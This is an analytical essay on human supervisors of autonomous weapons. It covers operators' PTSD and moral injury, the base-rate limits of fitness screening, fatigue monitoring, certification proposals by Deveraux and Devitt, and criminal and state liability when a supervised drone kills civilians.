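The 2014 paper also cites a review of Air Force records, which found that fewer than 1 per cent of drone operators had been diagnosed with PTSD and were receiving treatment for it. In the paper's own anonymous survey, 4.3 per cent reported the symptoms. Some of them may not have had the disorder, because a symptom checklist cannot establish a diagnosis. Even so, a medical officer who read only the files, as the military nuclear programme normally requires, would probably miss most of the people with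 symptoms. Asking operators directly might not help much either, because a fitness test could not promise, as the survey did, that commanders would not see their answers.

### Moral injury

A PTSD checklist may also miss moral injury, the guilt, shame and turmoil that can follow when people do something, or fail to prevent something, that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Xue and colleagues argue that moral injury is central to the distress of drone operators, who are in no physical danger but may watch people for days before killing them and review the footage afterwards.

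They report that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than crews who only do surveillance, though the two groups may not differ in diagnosed PTSD. They call part of this evidence preliminary. The 2019 Air Force survey offers some support. People who had more often felt partly responsible for the injury or death of bystanders were more likely to meet the PTSD criteria, whether or not anyone had foreseen the risk to the bystanders.

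It is hard to know how this would carry over to autonomous weapons. A supervisor might feel less guilt about a target that a machine chose, or more guilt about having missed a chance to stop the attack.

### Do symptoms lead to worse decisions?

These surveys recorded how crews said they felt. They did not measure crews' decisions about the use of force, including whether they misidentified targets, fired too early or failed to stop a bad strike. The 2014 survey was anonymous, so nobody could have matched its responses to records of such errors.

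Indirect evidence suggests that PTSD would have some effect on supervision. Trouble sleeping and difficulty concentrating were among the most common complaints in the 2014 survey, and both would make it harder to supervise a weapon. Brady and colleagues cite research in which anxiety made people's working memory less accurate. But we can't tell from these findings how many extra mistakes a supervisor with PTSD would make, or what kind. A person who is always on edge might see an attack where there is none. Someone troubled by a bystander's death might check the next target more carefully than others would, or hesitate too long to stop a real missile.

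Removing everyone with symptoms would assume a link that these studies do not establish. There is a better case for acting on specific problems that plainly affect the work, such as being unable to concentrate through a shift, whatever the supervisor's diagnosis.

### Why a good test can still flag the wrong people

Even if researchers established the link, rare problems would still be hard to screen for. Suppose a military has 10,000 supervisors, 1 per cent of whom are dangerously unfit, and uses a test that flags 80 per cent of the unfit and clears 90 per cent of the rest. The test would flag 80 of the 100 unfit supervisors, but also 990 of the 9,900 fit ones. Only about 7.5 per cent of the 1,070 people flagged would be unfit.

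If a share *p* of people are unfit, and the test catches a share *s* of them and clears a share *c* of the fit people, the proportion of flagged people who are unfit is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)). When *p* is small enough, most flagged people are fit, because the test is given to so many more fit people than unfit ones.

The test is still informative about the people it clears. Only 20 of those 8,930 supervisors are unfit, or about one in 450 instead of one in 100. But if the military removed everyone the test flagged, it would lose more than a tenth of its supervisors. If nobody replaced them, the rest would have to work about 12 per cent more hours, and some would become dangerously tired.

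An accuracy of 80 per cent may also be optimistic. The cut-off that Carretta considered would have flagged about 34 per cent of the students who failed and cleared about 89 per cent of those who passed. Failing a course is different from being dangerously unfit, but if a fitness test performed no better, only about 3 per cent of the supervisors it flagged would be unfit.

A second assessment makes a finding of unfitness considerably more reliable. If the 1,070 flagged supervisors see a clinician who is as accurate as the test and whose mistakes are unrelated to the test's, the clinician correctly confirms 64 as unfit and wrongly confirms 99 who are fit. About 39 per cent of the people flagged twice are then unfit. However, 36 unfit supervisors get through instead of 20.

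The improvement depends on the clinician's mistakes being independent of the test's. A clinician who has read the test result, or who asks the same questions again, will tend to repeat the test's errors. If the clinician cleared half of the 990 healthy people instead of 90 per cent, only 11 per cent of those flagged twice would be unfit.

A larger share of flags is correct when the problem is common. If 20 per cent of supervisors were too tired to do the job safely on a given day, a fatigue test with the same accuracy would flag 1,600 tired supervisors and 800 alert ones, so two out of three flags would be correct. The 20 per cent figure is also invented, though it falls within the range that drone operators reported for exhaustion.

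| | Rare unfitness, one test | Rare unfitness, two independent tests | Common fatigue, one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the problem | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 64 | 1,600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 990 | 99 | 800 |
| Missed | 20 | 36 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 7.5% | 39% | 67% |

Wrongly failing a fatigue test also does a supervisor less harm than wrongly failing a psychological test, because the supervisor misses a shift rather than possibly losing a career.

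### Watching for tiredness during a shift

A fatigue model is the simplest tool because it needs no sensors at the console. It estimates alertness from how long a person has been awake, how much they have slept in recent days and the time on their body clock. A commander could run it on next week's roster and see that a supervisor who has just worked several night shifts will be least alert at four in the morning. That would suit drone units, where more than a third of crew members changed shifts every 30 days, according to the 2014 survey.

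The model predicts how an average person would feel on that schedule. It will be wrong about someone who needs unusually little sleep or someone who spent their rest period lying awake. Wristbands that record movement can provide better sleep data, though they may count lying still as sleep.

Eye tracking measures the person directly, using a camera to record how long the eyelids stay closed, how often the person blinks and where they look. Slow, long blinks suggest drowsiness, and a gaze that stops moving around the screen suggests drifting attention. But eye tracking doesn't show whether the person understands what they are looking at. On the Vincennes, an eye tracker might have shown the sailor looking at the airliner's altitude while he wrongly reported that the plane was descending.

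Heart sensors measure the pulse and small variations in the time between beats, which change with stress and effort but also with coffee, illness and movement. A racing heart may also be a healthy response to an incoming missile. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up the slower brain rhythms that accompany drowsiness, but a clenched jaw or a turn of the head can disturb the signal. People differ enough in both measures that each supervisor would need a personal baseline.

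These devices are probably less accurate on a real shift than in a laboratory. In the laboratory, researchers can fit the sensors carefully, use good light, and compare volunteers who slept well with volunteers who stayed up all night. On a real shift, most people are somewhere in between, and there is no certain way to tell who is too tired. None of the drone-crew surveys discussed here used such sensors, so they provide no error rates for a working console. A military would need to measure those rates itself before using a device to decide who leaves the post.

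A drowsiness monitor that checks constantly can raise frequent false alarms even if its error rate is low. Suppose it checks once a minute and wrongly flags an alert supervisor in 1 per cent of checks. It would raise about five false alarms in an eight-hour shift, and the crew would soon learn to ignore it. The designers could require several warning signs in a row before the alarm sounds, but it would then come minutes late, perhaps after a Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire.

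### Test targets

Sleepiness is only an indirect sign of poor judgement. Inserting false targets into the supervisor's work and recording the response tests judgement more directly. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. For an analyst who approves targets, the software could occasionally propose a building that is clearly a hospital and record whether the analyst rejects it.

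A handful of tests is weak evidence about one person. A supervisor who catches 95 per cent of test targets still has a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one in ten, so a rule that removed people after a single miss would remove many good ones. Someone who catches only 80 per cent has an 11 per cent chance of catching all ten. Over 50 tests the difference is much clearer, because the better supervisor would miss two or three on average and the other would miss ten. Collecting that many results might take weeks, so test targets are more useful for identifying people who are consistently careless than someone who is exhausted on a particular night.

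Tests also change the behaviour they measure. People are more likely to overlook something they almost never see, so regular tests may keep supervisors more alert. That is a good reason to use tests, but the scores would then overstate how well supervisors perform when nobody is testing them.

The method could be dangerous with a live air-defence weapon. The F-18 shootdown began with a false missile track, and a test target that reached the launchers could cause a similar accident. A crew used to tests might also dismiss a real missile as a test. An army could avoid both dangers by testing crews on a simulator during quiet periods of their normal shifts, while another crew supervised the weapon. Crews would then be as tired during the test as they usually are on duty.

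## Should such standards apply to weapon supervisors, and to which of them?

The evidence on testing supports light, frequent checks for fatigue more than attempts to identify the rare dangerous supervisor, but a military could still choose between four policies. It could extend the nuclear reliability programme to weapon supervisors. It could require a medical certificate and protected rest, as aviation does. It could certify only competence. Or it could set no standard for individuals and instead adjust the weapon's design, the pace of operations and the number of staff.

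Two recent proposals favour the last two policies. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) asks the Pentagon to certify the training of people who use autonomous weapons. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends changes to design, testing and working methods. Neither proposes psychological screening or a procedure for removing an unfit supervisor. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) comes closer to a personal standard, saying that commanders must be mentally capable of the job and suggesting tests of their memory, reasoning and decision-making.

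### Extending the nuclear programme

Under the first policy, a supervisor would need a background investigation, a review of medical records and continuous observation by a commander who could suspend the certificate. The case for this is strongest where one person could cause a catastrophe, because even an expensive and inaccurate screening test may then be worth having. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that Bruce Blair, a former missile crewman, had worked out how to launch at least 150 nuclear missiles without authorisation.

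Few weapon supervisors could do great damage alone. A Patriot officer could kill everyone on an airliner, but works beside two other people who might notice that something is wrong. An infantryman with a few small drones could do less damage.

The obvious objection is that nuclear programmes cover relatively few people, while armies want very large numbers of drones. Suppose a military has 50,000 supervisors, and each annual interview takes a psychologist two hours, including paperwork. If each psychologist can spend 1,000 hours a year on these interviews, the military needs 100 psychologists, which a large force could probably afford. Mistakes would be a greater burden. If the psychologists wrongly flagged 10 per cent of healthy supervisors, the military would have to re-examine nearly 5,000 people a year and cover their shifts in the meantime.

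Supporters can reply that nobody has to certify all 50,000. The nuclear programme already selects by post, and a military could likewise reserve the full programme for posts in which one person could cause mass death before anyone else could step in, such as that of a lone operator able to release a very large swarm. This answers the objection about numbers, but it would leave most supervisors outside the programme.

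### A medical certificate and protected rest

An aviation-style rule would be less demanding. A clinician would periodically examine supervisors for conditions that clearly affect the work, such as psychosis or an untreated sleep disorder. Between examinations, supervisors would have to stand down when ill, and commanders would have to give them a minimum period of rest before each shift. Nobody would investigate their debts or their attitude to the mission.

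This fits what is known about supervisors' errors better than the nuclear model does, because lost sleep clearly harms judgement and a commander can find out about it beforehand. The medical examination is harder to defend, because clinicians have not shown how many extra mistakes a supervisor with a given diagnosis would make. The list of disqualifying conditions should therefore be short.

Even a short list could deter people from seeking help, as the nuclear programmes may already do. American drone crews report far more symptoms in anonymous surveys than appear in their medical files, perhaps partly because they fear losing their jobs.

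A military could reduce this fear by extending protections that the nuclear programmes already give in some cases. The clinician would tell the commander only whether the supervisor is fit for duty, and pay would continue during a suspension. The military could also keep shifts missed because of tiredness out of the personnel file. Some people would still hide serious illness, because they could still be permanently removed. But few would probably hide tiredness, since it carries less stigma than illness and usually passes in a day or two.

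Removing an unfit supervisor is a bigger problem in combat, where there may be nobody competent left to take over. If the commander of a Patriot battery with three crews suspends one of the three officers for a month and no replacement arrives, the other two must average 84 hours a week instead of 56, which would exhaust them.

The commander therefore has to compare the unfit supervisor with the actual substitute. If exhaustion doubles an officer's errors and the only substitute would make three times as many as a rested officer, the exhausted officer should stay until someone better is available. A drunk or delusional officer, however, might fire on a friendly aircraft for no reason, so it would be safer to hand the sector to a neighbouring battery or accept a gap in the defences for an hour.

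A rest rule works only if there are enough crews to relieve one another, so a military that adopted one would have to train spare crews before a war. It should also record every waiver of the rule, as nuclear plants must.

### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux, an Army major and strategist, published his monograph in January 2026, five months before the White House ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. He complains that the directive covers the development of autonomous weapons at length but barely covers their use. He also thinks the debate over whether a human is in, on or out of the loop focuses too much on the last seconds of a strike. People design the weapon, give it a mission, and choose when and where to release it, so he argues that a human is always in the loop if one counts these earlier decisions.

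The first of the four pillars in Deveraux's framework is certification. One organisation, such as the Army's centre for artillery or its centre for aviation, would take charge of doctrine and training for autonomous weapons. Soldiers who passed the course would receive an "additional skill identifier", a formal mark of qualification that would let the Army track them. Deveraux would model the course on the one for joint fires observers, which combines classroom work with simulated missions that evaluators grade. The missions are supposed to test expertise and flexibility in complex situations, which would be an improvement on Patriot evaluations that mostly test procedure.

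The second pillar is authority, or who may release a weapon. Deveraux warns against reserving every release for the most senior officials, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one and limit how often units could use it. A division or joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion commander could release less controversial ones. He also wants the Pentagon to declare that a lawful planning process, carried out by a staff with the right training and certificates, satisfies the requirement for appropriate human judgement.

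Restrictions are the third pillar. The Pentagon could forbid certain uses outright, such as attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. But Deveraux thinks commanders should set most limits for each mission, using a checklist. The staff would have to specify on it the weapon's flight paths, the area in which it may attack, how long it may operate without human contact, and which targets it may attack in each phase of the operation.

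The fourth pillar is accountability. After an unintended engagement, investigators with technical expertise would examine the whole mission, including the choice of weapon and the identification of targets. They would enter the incident in a database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation accidents. Deveraux adds that the Army does not always have to fire the commander or operator when a mission goes wrong.

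His strongest evidence that early judgement can be enough comes from naval mines. During the Cold War, the US Navy's CAPTOR mine lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at them. Its designers had built it to ignore surface ships. Once the Navy had placed and activated the mine, nobody approved its choice of target, so all the human judgement came earlier.

But another of Deveraux's examples suggests a limit to the planner's judgement. In the 1990s and early 2000s the Pentagon developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small munition that could search an area for ground targets by itself. It passed its tests but was never fielded. According to Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary whom Deveraux cites, officials feared that it would hit the wrong thing, especially if it searched a larger area or flew for longer. The planner's judgement depends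 on a forecast of what will be in the area, and that forecast becomes less reliable with time and distance.

Certification also does not account for the planner's condition. Under Deveraux's framework, a certified staff that had been awake for two days could still, on paper, supply appropriate judgement, and nobody would lose the skill identifier for being unfit. If he is right that the judgement before launch matters most, the planners' fitness matters at least as much as the console operator's. His argument about timing therefore shifts the case for a fitness standard to headquarters staff but does not defeat it.

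### Deciding while there is time to think

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, also wants people to make the important decisions early, but she focuses more on the state they are in when they decide. Some weapons act too fast for a person to follow. Others, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, do so little for so long that nobody can stay attentive. In both cases, she would have a commander write an "advance control directive" before the mission.

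She takes the idea from medicine, where an advance care directive records which treatments a patient would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Doctors and relatives then rely on a decision the patient made while able to think clearly.

The military version would begin with planning. A commander would work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and people with operational experience. They would slow down the fast weapon and speed up the slow one, so that a person could follow each choice it made. The commander would then sign a document that set out:

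- what the weapon can do, and the conditions it can operate in
- which missions and actions the commander permits
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for the weapon's built-in functions, and who for the behaviour the commander authorised
- what the weapon must record for review afterwards

The weapon would act within those limits while out of contact and provide its record when contact resumed. Devitt expects the commander who signs to know the weapon in detail. More senior officers would need to understand a summary of its main decision points, and perhaps accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

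Devitt acknowledges a good deal of evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways that nobody discussed. Conditions in war change at least as unpredictably. She answers that a machine, unlike a patient, can be confined to a few functions and will not change its mind about the agreement. This is a fair reply for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, which is among her examples of less controversial uses. It is weaker for a weapon that searches a town, because the machine may keep following the agreement after the facts it was based on have changed.

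The comparison with medicine suggests a practical fitness check. A patient's directive carries weight only if the patient had the mental capacity to make it and knew the relevant facts. A military could apply the same test to the commander on the day of signing. If the commander is exhausted, the signing can usually wait until morning, whereas a missile crew can't delay its decisions until it has rested. Checking commanders would also involve far fewer people than checking the operators at every console.

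A directive might also call for a different kind of commander. Devitt reviews the qualities that the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz wanted in a commander and concludes that courage in the face of danger matters less for someone who plans in safety. She would look for patience, attention to detail and openness to experts from other fields. Like the experts' lists of qualities for drone crews, these are reasonable guesses that nobody has yet compared with results.

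### Changing the work instead of screening the worker

The AutoPractices toolkit is the most detailed version of the fourth policy. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled it from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people from military, legal, technical and political fields. The AutoPractices Project's goal is that people working with military AI can understand and foresee what the system will do, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that makes a difference.

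It recommends that before anyone builds the system, officials decide where it may be used, assess whether routine use would erode people's skills, and match the amount of human intervention to the risk. During operation, commanders could slow the tempo, have several operators review a targeting decision, or let operators override the system or switch it off.

The AutoPractices Project advises designers to model users' stress and fatigue when designing interfaces, and trainers to help people cope with both. One participant wanted operators to be "in the right mental state to process information" and make decisions they feel responsible for. But the practices do not include taking exhausted operators off duty, and operators eventually need sleep even if a good interface reduces the harm they do when tired.

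The toolkit also records its participants' recommendations, but the researchers did not test whether the recommended practices reduce errors. Some of the practices have a plausible basis in past accidents. For example, a clearer display of firing mode might have prevented the F-18 shootdown. Slowing the tempo is a less reliable remedy because the enemy often sets the pace in air defence.

Supporters of this policy can raise a serious objection to the other three, that a certificate may make a job nobody can do look respectable. Deveraux himself doubts that human oversight of missile defences is as meaningful as its supporters believe, because operators have so little time and tend to trust the machine. Devitt calls a sane soldier a "cooked apple" if a system has left them with too little awareness or power to be responsible for its decisions. She also expects that people who cannot keep up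 with a machine may avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, to escape blame.

Screening would do almost nothing in such a job. Suppose fit crews stop 20 per cent of a weapon's wrong shots, and the 5 per cent of crews who are unfit stop none. Replacing every unfit crew with a fit one would raise the share of wrong shots stopped from 19 per cent to 20.

The best reply is to test whether anyone can do the job before testing who is fit for it. Evaluators could stage wrong engagements in a simulator and count how many a rested, healthy, well-trained crew stops in time. If the crew fails to stop most of them, nobody should be certified to supervise that weapon. Commanders would then have to restrict where it operates or admit that it runs unsupervised. In the American system, a base-defence weapon that nobody can effectively supervise would have a weak claim to its exemption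 from senior review.

### Major Hering's question

If judgement before launch matters as much as Deveraux and Devitt think, a standard that covered only console operators would miss some of the most important people. An old nuclear case shows how awkward it is to extend such a standard to people higher in the chain of command.

In 1973, during President Nixon's Watergate scandal, Harold Hering was training to launch Minuteman nuclear missiles. He was an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, Hering asked his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He had assumed that some checks and balances existed to stop one man from launching the weapons on a whim.

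The Air Force removed him from the course. Slate reports that he appealed for two years and told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders. The Air Force replied that he had no need to know how to tell whether a launch order was lawful. He said he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He lost the appeal, left the Air Force and became a long-distance lorry driver.

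Slate's writer admires Hering and dedicated a book to him. The Air Force had a better argument than Slate's account of its reply suggests. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on enemies believing that crews will launch promptly. If each crew first investigated the president's state of mind, an enemy might doubt that a retaliatory strike would come. Hering later wondered whether he had been a good match for the job, though he said he would ask the question again.

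His case still shows two weaknesses in fitness standards. One is that they tend not to cover the most senior decision-makers. The Air Force was willing to judge whether a major was suitable to turn a launch key, but no comparable procedure covered the president who could order him to turn it. Slate repeats a report that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger privately told officers to check any unusual order from Nixon with him. If that is true, the safeguard against an unfit president depended on one official's initiative.

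The other weakness is that a commander can mistake a conscientious question for unreliability. The present nuclear programme requires "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", and a commander could easily use that phrase against someone like Hering. A standard for weapon supervisors should therefore separate illness and exhaustion from disagreement. A supervisor who refuses every lawful order to fire cannot do the job, but no supervisor should ever be removed for asking whether an order is lawful. Someone outside the chain of command should hear any appeal against removal, because the immediate superior may have given the order that the supervisor questioned.

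A workable rule would apply the standard to anyone whose mistake could kill people before somebody else had time to correct it. That includes the battalion's tactical director, whose order to ready the launchers led to the F-18 shootdown, and a planner who alone sets the limits for a weapon that will be out of contact. Higher up, decisions usually take longer and involve more people, so requiring a second signature and written reasons would often protect against one person's bad judgement better than an annual medical. A general who can order a weapon's release alone and immediately should meet the same rest and sobriety rules as the lieutenant, and an officer of at least equal rank should be able to enforce them. A president's fitness is a constitutional matter and could not be settled by a military certificate.

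### Three supervisors

The choice of policy depends a good deal on how much time the supervisor has, how much harm a mistake can do, and whether anyone else is available. The table applies the four policies to three posts.

| | Air-defence watch officer | Analyst approving targets | Infantry drone operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reliability programme | Hard to justify while a crew shares the console | Hard to justify if others check each target | Too many people for the harm it would prevent |
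| Medical certificate and rest | Both | Rest rules, with an examination if there is a concern | Basic medical check; combat would defeat fixed rest rules |
| Certificate of competence | Yes, including decisions under time pressure | Yes, including tests with planted false targets | Yes, for at least two soldiers in each platoon |
| Design, tempo and staffing | Clear display of firing mode; a spare crew | A limit on targets per hour; a second reviewer | Strict limits on area, time and type of target |

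The case for a personal standard is strongest for the air-defence officer. The officer may have 30 seconds to decide whether to fire on an aircraft that may be carrying hundreds of people, and the post has a fixed console and a roster, so a rest rule is practical. The battery commander could order an unfit officer's removal, as could the tactical director during a shift if the commander were unavailable. The officer from the next certified crew would take over. The handover should always include the firing mode and the state of the launchers, since a replacement who did not know them could repeat the mistake of 2003. If the tactical director were unfit, the battalion commander would have to act.

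An analyst usually has more time than a watch officer, so other people can catch a mistake before anyone fires. The officer who runs the targeting cell could send a tired analyst home and pass the queue to a colleague. That colleague should also recheck any targets the analyst approved earlier in the shift that nobody has struck yet. If no other analyst is free, most targets can wait. This reasoning fails if the cell approves targets in seconds or if the second reviewer simply trusts the first. The analyst's job would then be closer to the watch officer's, with less help, and would need similar rest rules and a slower queue.

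The infantry operator is the hardest case. Deveraux imagines a "drone bubble", in which small armed drones hover around a unit and fly into enemy aircraft and drones. A certified soldier supervises them on a tablet and can end the mission. If the enemy attacks or threatens to overrun the unit, the commander can free that soldier to fight and let the drones operate without supervision. Supervision would stop when the unit was most frightened and least able to judge a target.

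A platoon leader could take the tablet from an operator who was no longer coping and give it to a second certified soldier, but a small unit under fire may not have one. Deveraux would let the drones continue unsupervised, and he has a point, because many of their targets would be other drones and a mistake would often destroy only a machine. But he expects the drones to meet helicopters and aeroplanes too, and he admits that they may struggle to tell friend from foe. Before the patrol, the commander could order that unsupervised drones attack only small drones, and only for a fixed time. This would be a short advance control directive, which someone could write while rested. But it would leave the platoon without the drones' protection against an enemy helicopter, and some commanders would reasonably refuse that risk.

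## Who is legally responsible when a supervised weapon hits the wrong target?

Suppose an armed drone on patrol finds a vehicle, classifies it as an enemy military truck and requests its supervisor's permission to fire. The drone has usually been right, and the supervisor approves within five seconds. The vehicle is a civilian car, and the strike kills the four people in it. Coco (2023) uses a similar case in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* to ask whether the supervisor has committed a war crime. On his analysis, the International Criminal Court would probably not convict. The supervisor's country might still owe reparations, and the army could punish the supervisor for carelessness.

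### The state

A state is responsible when it breaches an international obligation through people whose conduct counts as its own. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains how this applies to autonomous weapons. The acts of a country's armed forces count as its own, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Nobody has to identify a guilty soldier unless the rule the state broke requires fault. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct, make full reparation and, if circumstances require, guarantee that the conduct will not happen again.

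The state that owns the drone therefore cannot avoid responsibility just because the supervisor made an honest mistake. But somebody still has to show that the state broke a rule, which is hard. The law of war forbids making civilians the object of an attack, and lawyers disagree about whether that covers only deliberate attacks. If only deliberate attacks count, a mistaken strike on a car would not breach this rule, though a reckless one might breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The rule against disproportionate attacks concerns the civilian harm that the attackers expected, and this supervisor expected none.

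The duty to take precautions is more promising. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. Breeze (2023) explains in *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee* that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. A missile crew may have only seconds to verify a target, but a drone following a car can often wait. If the supervisor could safely have watched the car for another minute, there is a good argument that the state breached this duty.

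Breeze describes a 2010 attack in Afghanistan that raised this problem. American analysts were tracking a mobile phone that they believed belonged to Mohammed Amin, a Taliban official who had supposedly taken the name Zabet Amanullah. Coalition forces attacked the convoy carrying the phone and killed ten people, according to a district governor. The coalition insisted that it had hit the right man, but people who investigated the attack concluded that the analysts had merged two identities, and that the dead man was a different Amanullah, travelling with an election candidate. Breeze thinks the operators treated his place on the target list as proof that someone had already verified him, although a simple internet search could have confirmed his public career. A supervisor who approves a target because the drone has already classified it makes much the same assumption.

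Governments also disagree about accidents. The United States told the Geneva talks that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction does not in itself violate the law of war. Switzerland argued that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons and the resulting harm, including when a weapon malfunctions. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024), by a Canadian national security lawyer, is closer to the Swiss view. It argues that states that want the benefits of these weapons, knowing that they can be unpredictable, must accept responsibility for indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks. That is reasonable, but attributing a strike to a state does not settle whether the strike was unlawful.

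A state can also break the law long before a strike. It must teach its forces the law of war and give them access to legal advisers, and parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons. If the army never taught the supervisor how the drone tends to fail, that might itself be a breach. But Bo and colleagues point out that the treaties do not specify how much training is enough, and that states need not publish their weapon reviews. Other states rarely bring a claim over poor training alone. Because states bring these claims, the relatives of the people in the car would need a government to take up their case.

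### What a war crimes court would have to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. To convict the supervisor of attacking civilians, a prosecutor would have to prove that the supervisor directed the attack, that its target was civilian, and that the supervisor intended to target civilians. Pressing "approve" probably counts as directing an attack, though Coco does not treat this as settled. The case would be harder if the drone fired by default and the supervisor failed to stop it, because the prosecutor would have to rely on an omission.

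Knowledge is the bigger obstacle. Article 30 defines it as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the 2009 case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, the court's judges interpreted this as near certainty about the consequence. In the later cases against Germain Katanga and Bosco Ntaganda, they accepted that an attack's indiscriminate nature can help to prove that the attacker meant to hit civilians. But the attacker must at least have known that civilians were there, and our supervisor thought the car was a military truck.

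A charge of causing excessive civilian harm would probably fail too. Prosecutors would have to prove the supervisor knew that the harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. A footnote in the court's definitions of crimes also requires the defendant to have made that judgement personally. A supervisor who believed the drone's report that no civilians were nearby would have expected no civilian harm to compare with the advantage.

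Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness should be enough to convict. The Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I says that an attack on civilians is wilful even if the attacker is not certain of the result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this standard. A supervisor who thought "that could easily be a family car" and approved the strike anyway might be guilty under that standard, but would probably go free under the Rome Statute unless nearly certain that the car was civilian.

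Supporters of the broader standard argue that a person who knowingly gambles with civilians' lives deserves punishment even without wishing them dead. But almost any attack near civilians carries some known risk, so a loose definition of recklessness could turn lawful attacks into crimes. Bo and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to revive this dispute because users often cannot predict exactly what the weapons will hit.

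### When trust in the machine is an excuse

Coco argues that automation bias and complacency make war crimes harder to prove because they affect what the operator believes. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant if it means they lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, so a supervisor who foolishly but genuinely trusted a badly flawed drone could still use this defence. But a court may doubt that anyone sincerely held a very unreasonable belief. Mistaking one civilian for another would not be a defence.

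Excessive trust in the weapon can help a defendant even where recklessness is enough for liability. Recklessness in this sense requires noticing the risk, and a complacent supervisor may never think about it. Oddly, a supervisor who had doubts about the target and fired anyway would therefore be in more legal danger than one who had stopped paying attention hours earlier.

The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed closing part of this loophole by treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge. It would apply to someone who realised that the car was very probably civilian and deliberately avoided checking. Coco notes that no International Criminal Court judgment has adopted this reading, and that the prosecutor might still fail to prove the supervisor intended to hit civilians.

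Trust in the weapon is more likely to count against a supervisor who had been warned. Suppose a briefing had explained that the drone often mistakes cars for trucks at dusk, and that it had already done so twice that evening. A prosecutor could use those facts to argue that the supervisor must have been aware of the danger. The same facts would also help prove negligence, which covers risks that a person failed to notice but should have. In English law, negligence means falling below the standard of a reasonable person. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, requires a "gross deviation" from that standard.

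In a negligence case, automation bias may explain a supervisor's carelessness without excusing it. But if a careful person with the same training would also have trusted the weapon, the supervisor was not negligent. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 could have made that argument, because its instructors had taught the crew to trust the system.

The table shows how much the choice of standard matters, assuming that the prosecutor can prove everything else.

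| Supervisor's state of mind | Rome Statute | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the car was civilian | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Thought it might well be civilian, but approved anyway | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| Had no doubts, though a careful supervisor would have | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, if the lapse was serious enough |
| Had no doubts, and neither would a careful supervisor | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

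Countries can write a lower standard of fault into their own laws on war crimes. Coco suggests that they consider offences of negligence, or even strict liability, for people who use autonomous weapons, with lighter sentences than for deliberate crimes. He also raises the idea of requiring operators to explain in full why they approved or did not veto a target. An analyst could give that explanation before a strike, but a missile crew with 30 seconds to decide would not have time.

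Coco cites early experiments in which people followed a machine's mistakes less often when they had to answer for their decisions, though he acknowledges that researchers dispute this effect. If the effect is real, stricter liability could prevent some deaths as well as punish people for them.

### Could the commander be liable instead?

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be criminally liable for crimes by subordinates. A prosecutor broadly has to prove four things:

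1. The superior had effective control over the subordinates.
2. The subordinates committed a crime or were about to.
3. The superior knew this, or should have known.
4. The superior failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crime or have it punished.

Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute set different standards for what a commander must have known. Article 86 of the protocol covers superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a breach was happening or about to happen. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders who "should have known", which seems to make it harder to escape responsibility by not asking questions. Article 28 also requires that the crime result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Article 87 of the protocol sets out commanders' duties, including making sure that their troops know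 the rules and acting to prevent, stop and report breaches.

The drone case fails on the second element, which requires a crime by a subordinate. A drone cannot commit a crime because it is not a person, and the supervisor did not commit one if the mistake was honest. The commander therefore cannot be liable for a subordinate's crime, even after failing to deal with obvious complacency in the unit. Punishing a machine also makes little sense, although a commander can withdraw a faulty drone from use.

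Coco discusses a proposal by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias to get round this problem. They argue that "crime" could mean a forbidden act, regardless of the state of mind of the person or machine that carried it out. A commander could then be liable for failing to prevent an autonomous weapon from attacking civilians. Courts have not adopted this minority view. It also depends on a disputed reading of command responsibility as a separate offence of neglecting one's duty, rather than a share in the subordinate's crime.

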